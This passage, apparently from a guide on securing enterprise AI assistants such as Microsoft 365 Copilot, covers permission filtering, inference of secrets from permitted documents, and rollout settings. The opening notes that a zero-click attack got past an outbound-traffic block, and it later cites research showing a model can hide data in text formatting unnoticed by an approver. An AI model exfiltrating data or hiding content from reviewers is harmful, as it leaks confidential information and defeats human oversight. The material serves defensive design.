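These limits need testing too. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that one ReLeak attack got past a documented block on outgoing traffic. A company can plant a marked value in a test account and check whether any feature can send it to an outside server the company owns.

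An approved list isn't enough for email, because Mara has good reasons to write to new customers. Here code can apply the same rule as for shared channels and summaries. If *V* is the set of people who will receive a message and *R*(*p*) is the set of people who may read passage *p*, the assistant may send the message without asking only if

*V* ⊆ *R*(*p*) for every passage *p* in the prompt

A message to the sales team about the sales targets passes the check. A message to a customer fails if the targets are in the prompt, even if the message never mentions them, because any passage in the prompt may have influenced what the model wrote.

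This rule would block many useful messages, so the program can let Mara approve the blocked ones after showing her the exact text and the recipient's full address. Approval works best when it is rare, since people who confirm 50 messages a day soon stop reading them. Approval can also miss hidden data. Fairoze and colleagues showed that a model can hide a number in the formatting of its text, where Mara would be unlikely to notice it.

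### Restricted facts in permitted passages

Mara can also learn about the job cuts from documents that the company meant her to read. Suppose the redundancy plan is properly restricted, but she can read three other documents: an office layout from the facilities team with 32 desks for sales from May, a calendar showing HR meetings with the sales team in March, and a recruitment page saying that sales has stopped hiring.

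Each has an innocent explanation. More people might be working from home, for instance, so the office needs fewer desks. Suppose Mara starts with a 10% suspicion of job cuts, or odds of 1:9, and that each fact is more likely if cuts are coming:

| What Mara reads | How many times as likely if cuts are coming | Her new odds | Chance of cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The office layout | 4 | 4:9 | 31% |
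| The HR meetings | 3 | 3:9 | 25% |
| The hiring freeze | 2 | 2:9 | 18% |
| All three | 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 | 24:9 | 73% |

Multiplying the numbers overstates the result because it treats the three facts as independent, when a hiring freeze could itself reduce the number of desks. Even so, she can learn far more from the three together than from any one of them. If the staff directory lists 40 people in sales, she can also estimate a cut of 40 − 32 = 8 people, a fifth of the team.

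Database specialists call this the *inference problem*. The permission filter's guarantee still holds, because removing the redundancy plan from the index would not change Mara's prompt. But the decision to cut jobs also led somebody to order fewer desks, and the office layout would reveal the cuts even if the plan had never been in the index.

A determined employee could always have pieced together a confidential plan by hand from documents they were allowed to read. An agent makes this quicker, because it can split a question about next quarter into searches about staffing, offices and budgets, then combine the results in one answer. The user may not have suspected that there was a plan before asking.

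No one can review every combination in advance, because there are about 21 trillion ways to choose three passages from 50,000 readable ones. Code could stop particular passages from appearing in the same prompt, but Mara could ask about them in separate conversations and combine the answers herself. It is more practical for the few people who know a secret to check whether others could infer it. Before the announcement, HR could question the assistant from a test account with Mara's permissions. If the answers revealed the secret, HR could restrict the office layout for a few weeks or give the meetings a vaguer title.

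Each such restriction also hides information from someone who needs it. For example, if the office manager's staff can't see the layout, they can't use it to order furniture.

### Permissions that are too narrow

Suppose Mara needs last year's travel costs for sales to prepare a budget. She should be able to read the finance folder that contains them, but nobody added "sales" to its access list, so the filter correctly leaves the figures out. The assistant replies that it found no figures, or uses an old estimate from a file she can read.

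On a shared drive, Mara might see a folder she can't open and ask for access. An assistant that hides forbidden documents well gives her no sign that they exist. Saltzer and Schroeder expected people to complain when a system wrongly refused them access, but Mara can't complain about a document she doesn't know about. The assistant could show the same notice under every answer, saying that it searches only the files she can open and explaining how to request access to others. Because the notice never changes, it reveals nothing about any particular document.

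The company can also measure the problem without involving the model. A reviewer takes a sample of questions from the sales team, runs each search without the permission filter, and lists the forbidden passages that ranked among the top ten. Most will be rightly forbidden, but if finance documents keep appearing for budget questions, the reviewer can ask the documents' owner whether the sales team should have access. The reviewer must be allowed to read everything in the results and should not share any of it with the employee who asked.

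Fear of leaks can also stop a company from using an assistant. *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reports a CoreView survey in which two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot because it might expose confidential data. CoreView also sells Microsoft 365 management software. Its result is compatible with Syskit's finding that 76% had deployed or piloted an AI tool, because a company can delay a deployment and go ahead later.

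### Whether to repair permissions first

Everyone in this debate agrees that companies should correct bad permissions, but they disagree about what the assistant should be able to search in the meantime.

Syskit's *Oversharing and Microsoft 365 Copilot* argues for prioritizing permissions. It objects to Restricted SharePoint Search, a Microsoft setting that limits company-wide search and Copilot to an approved list of up to 100 sites, because employees may no longer find the project files they need. Microsoft concedes that the setting can make Copilot's answers less complete, but recommends it so that deployment can continue while administrators review permissions.

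CIAOPS's *Restricted SharePoint Search Is Not the Fix You Think It Is* (2026) calls the setting "a stalling tactic". The setting doesn't change anyone's permissions, and Copilot can still use files from unapproved sites if the user recently opened them or a colleague shared them. Copilot would no longer help Alex find the budgeting site, but he could still open it if somebody sent him the address.

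Office 365 for IT Pros' *Restricting Access is The Most Important Step in a Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) recommends starting by giving Copilot to a few employees and using another setting, Restricted Content Discovery, to hide every site that might be confidential. Administrators could reopen a site once there was a business need. The article acknowledges that too little access removes much of Copilot's value, but argues that employees will be slow to trust AI tools again after a leak. It also recommends sensitivity labels for individual files. These labels depend on the kind of policy that failed in Copilot Chat in early 2026.

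Microsoft (2025) takes a middle position, in which companies repair permissions during the rollout. It tells its partners that this approach can sometimes let a company deploy Copilot across the whole organisation in two to four weeks. Microsoft sells Copilot, so it has an interest in a short timetable.

How long the review takes depends heavily on the company's size. If a reviewer needs 20 minutes per site, a firm with 60 sites can check them all in 20 hours and has little reason to launch the assistant before finishing. With 3,000 sites, the review would take one person 1,000 hours, or 25 working weeks. That company could review its 100 most useful sites in about 33 hours and let the assistant search only those at first.

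Acting hastily is risky in either case. Schafer (2026), in *Why businesses need to revisit Microsoft 365 permissions before rolling out Copilot*, warns that removing access without knowing why someone granted it can interrupt legitimate work, and advises including the people responsible for the information in permission reviews. Schafer's company sells such reviews, but the advice is sensible, since an IT department may not know why marketing needs a finance folder.

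According to Microsoft's *MC1395311* (2026), companies have been unable to turn on Restricted SharePoint Search since 31 July 2026, and it will stop working after 31 January 2027. Microsoft recommends replacing it with Restricted Content Discovery. Microsoft's *MC1427972* (2026) announced that Copilot would also stop showing recently used files from sites hidden this way, a change that closes one of the gaps CIAOPS described.

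The replacement has a weaker default, however, because a site that nobody has considered stays searchable, while an approved list would have excluded it. Alex's budgeting site is dangerous because most people don't know about it, so it is the kind of site an administrator would forget to hide. A company that builds its own assistant can keep the safer default by indexing only reviewed sites.

Companies that still use Restricted SharePoint Search have to act before it ends. Berry notes in *Restricted SharePoint Search Limits Copilot Results* (2024, updated July 2026) that there is no migration path to the new setting. If administrators do nothing, Copilot may be able to find the hidden sites again, with whatever permissions those sites had before.
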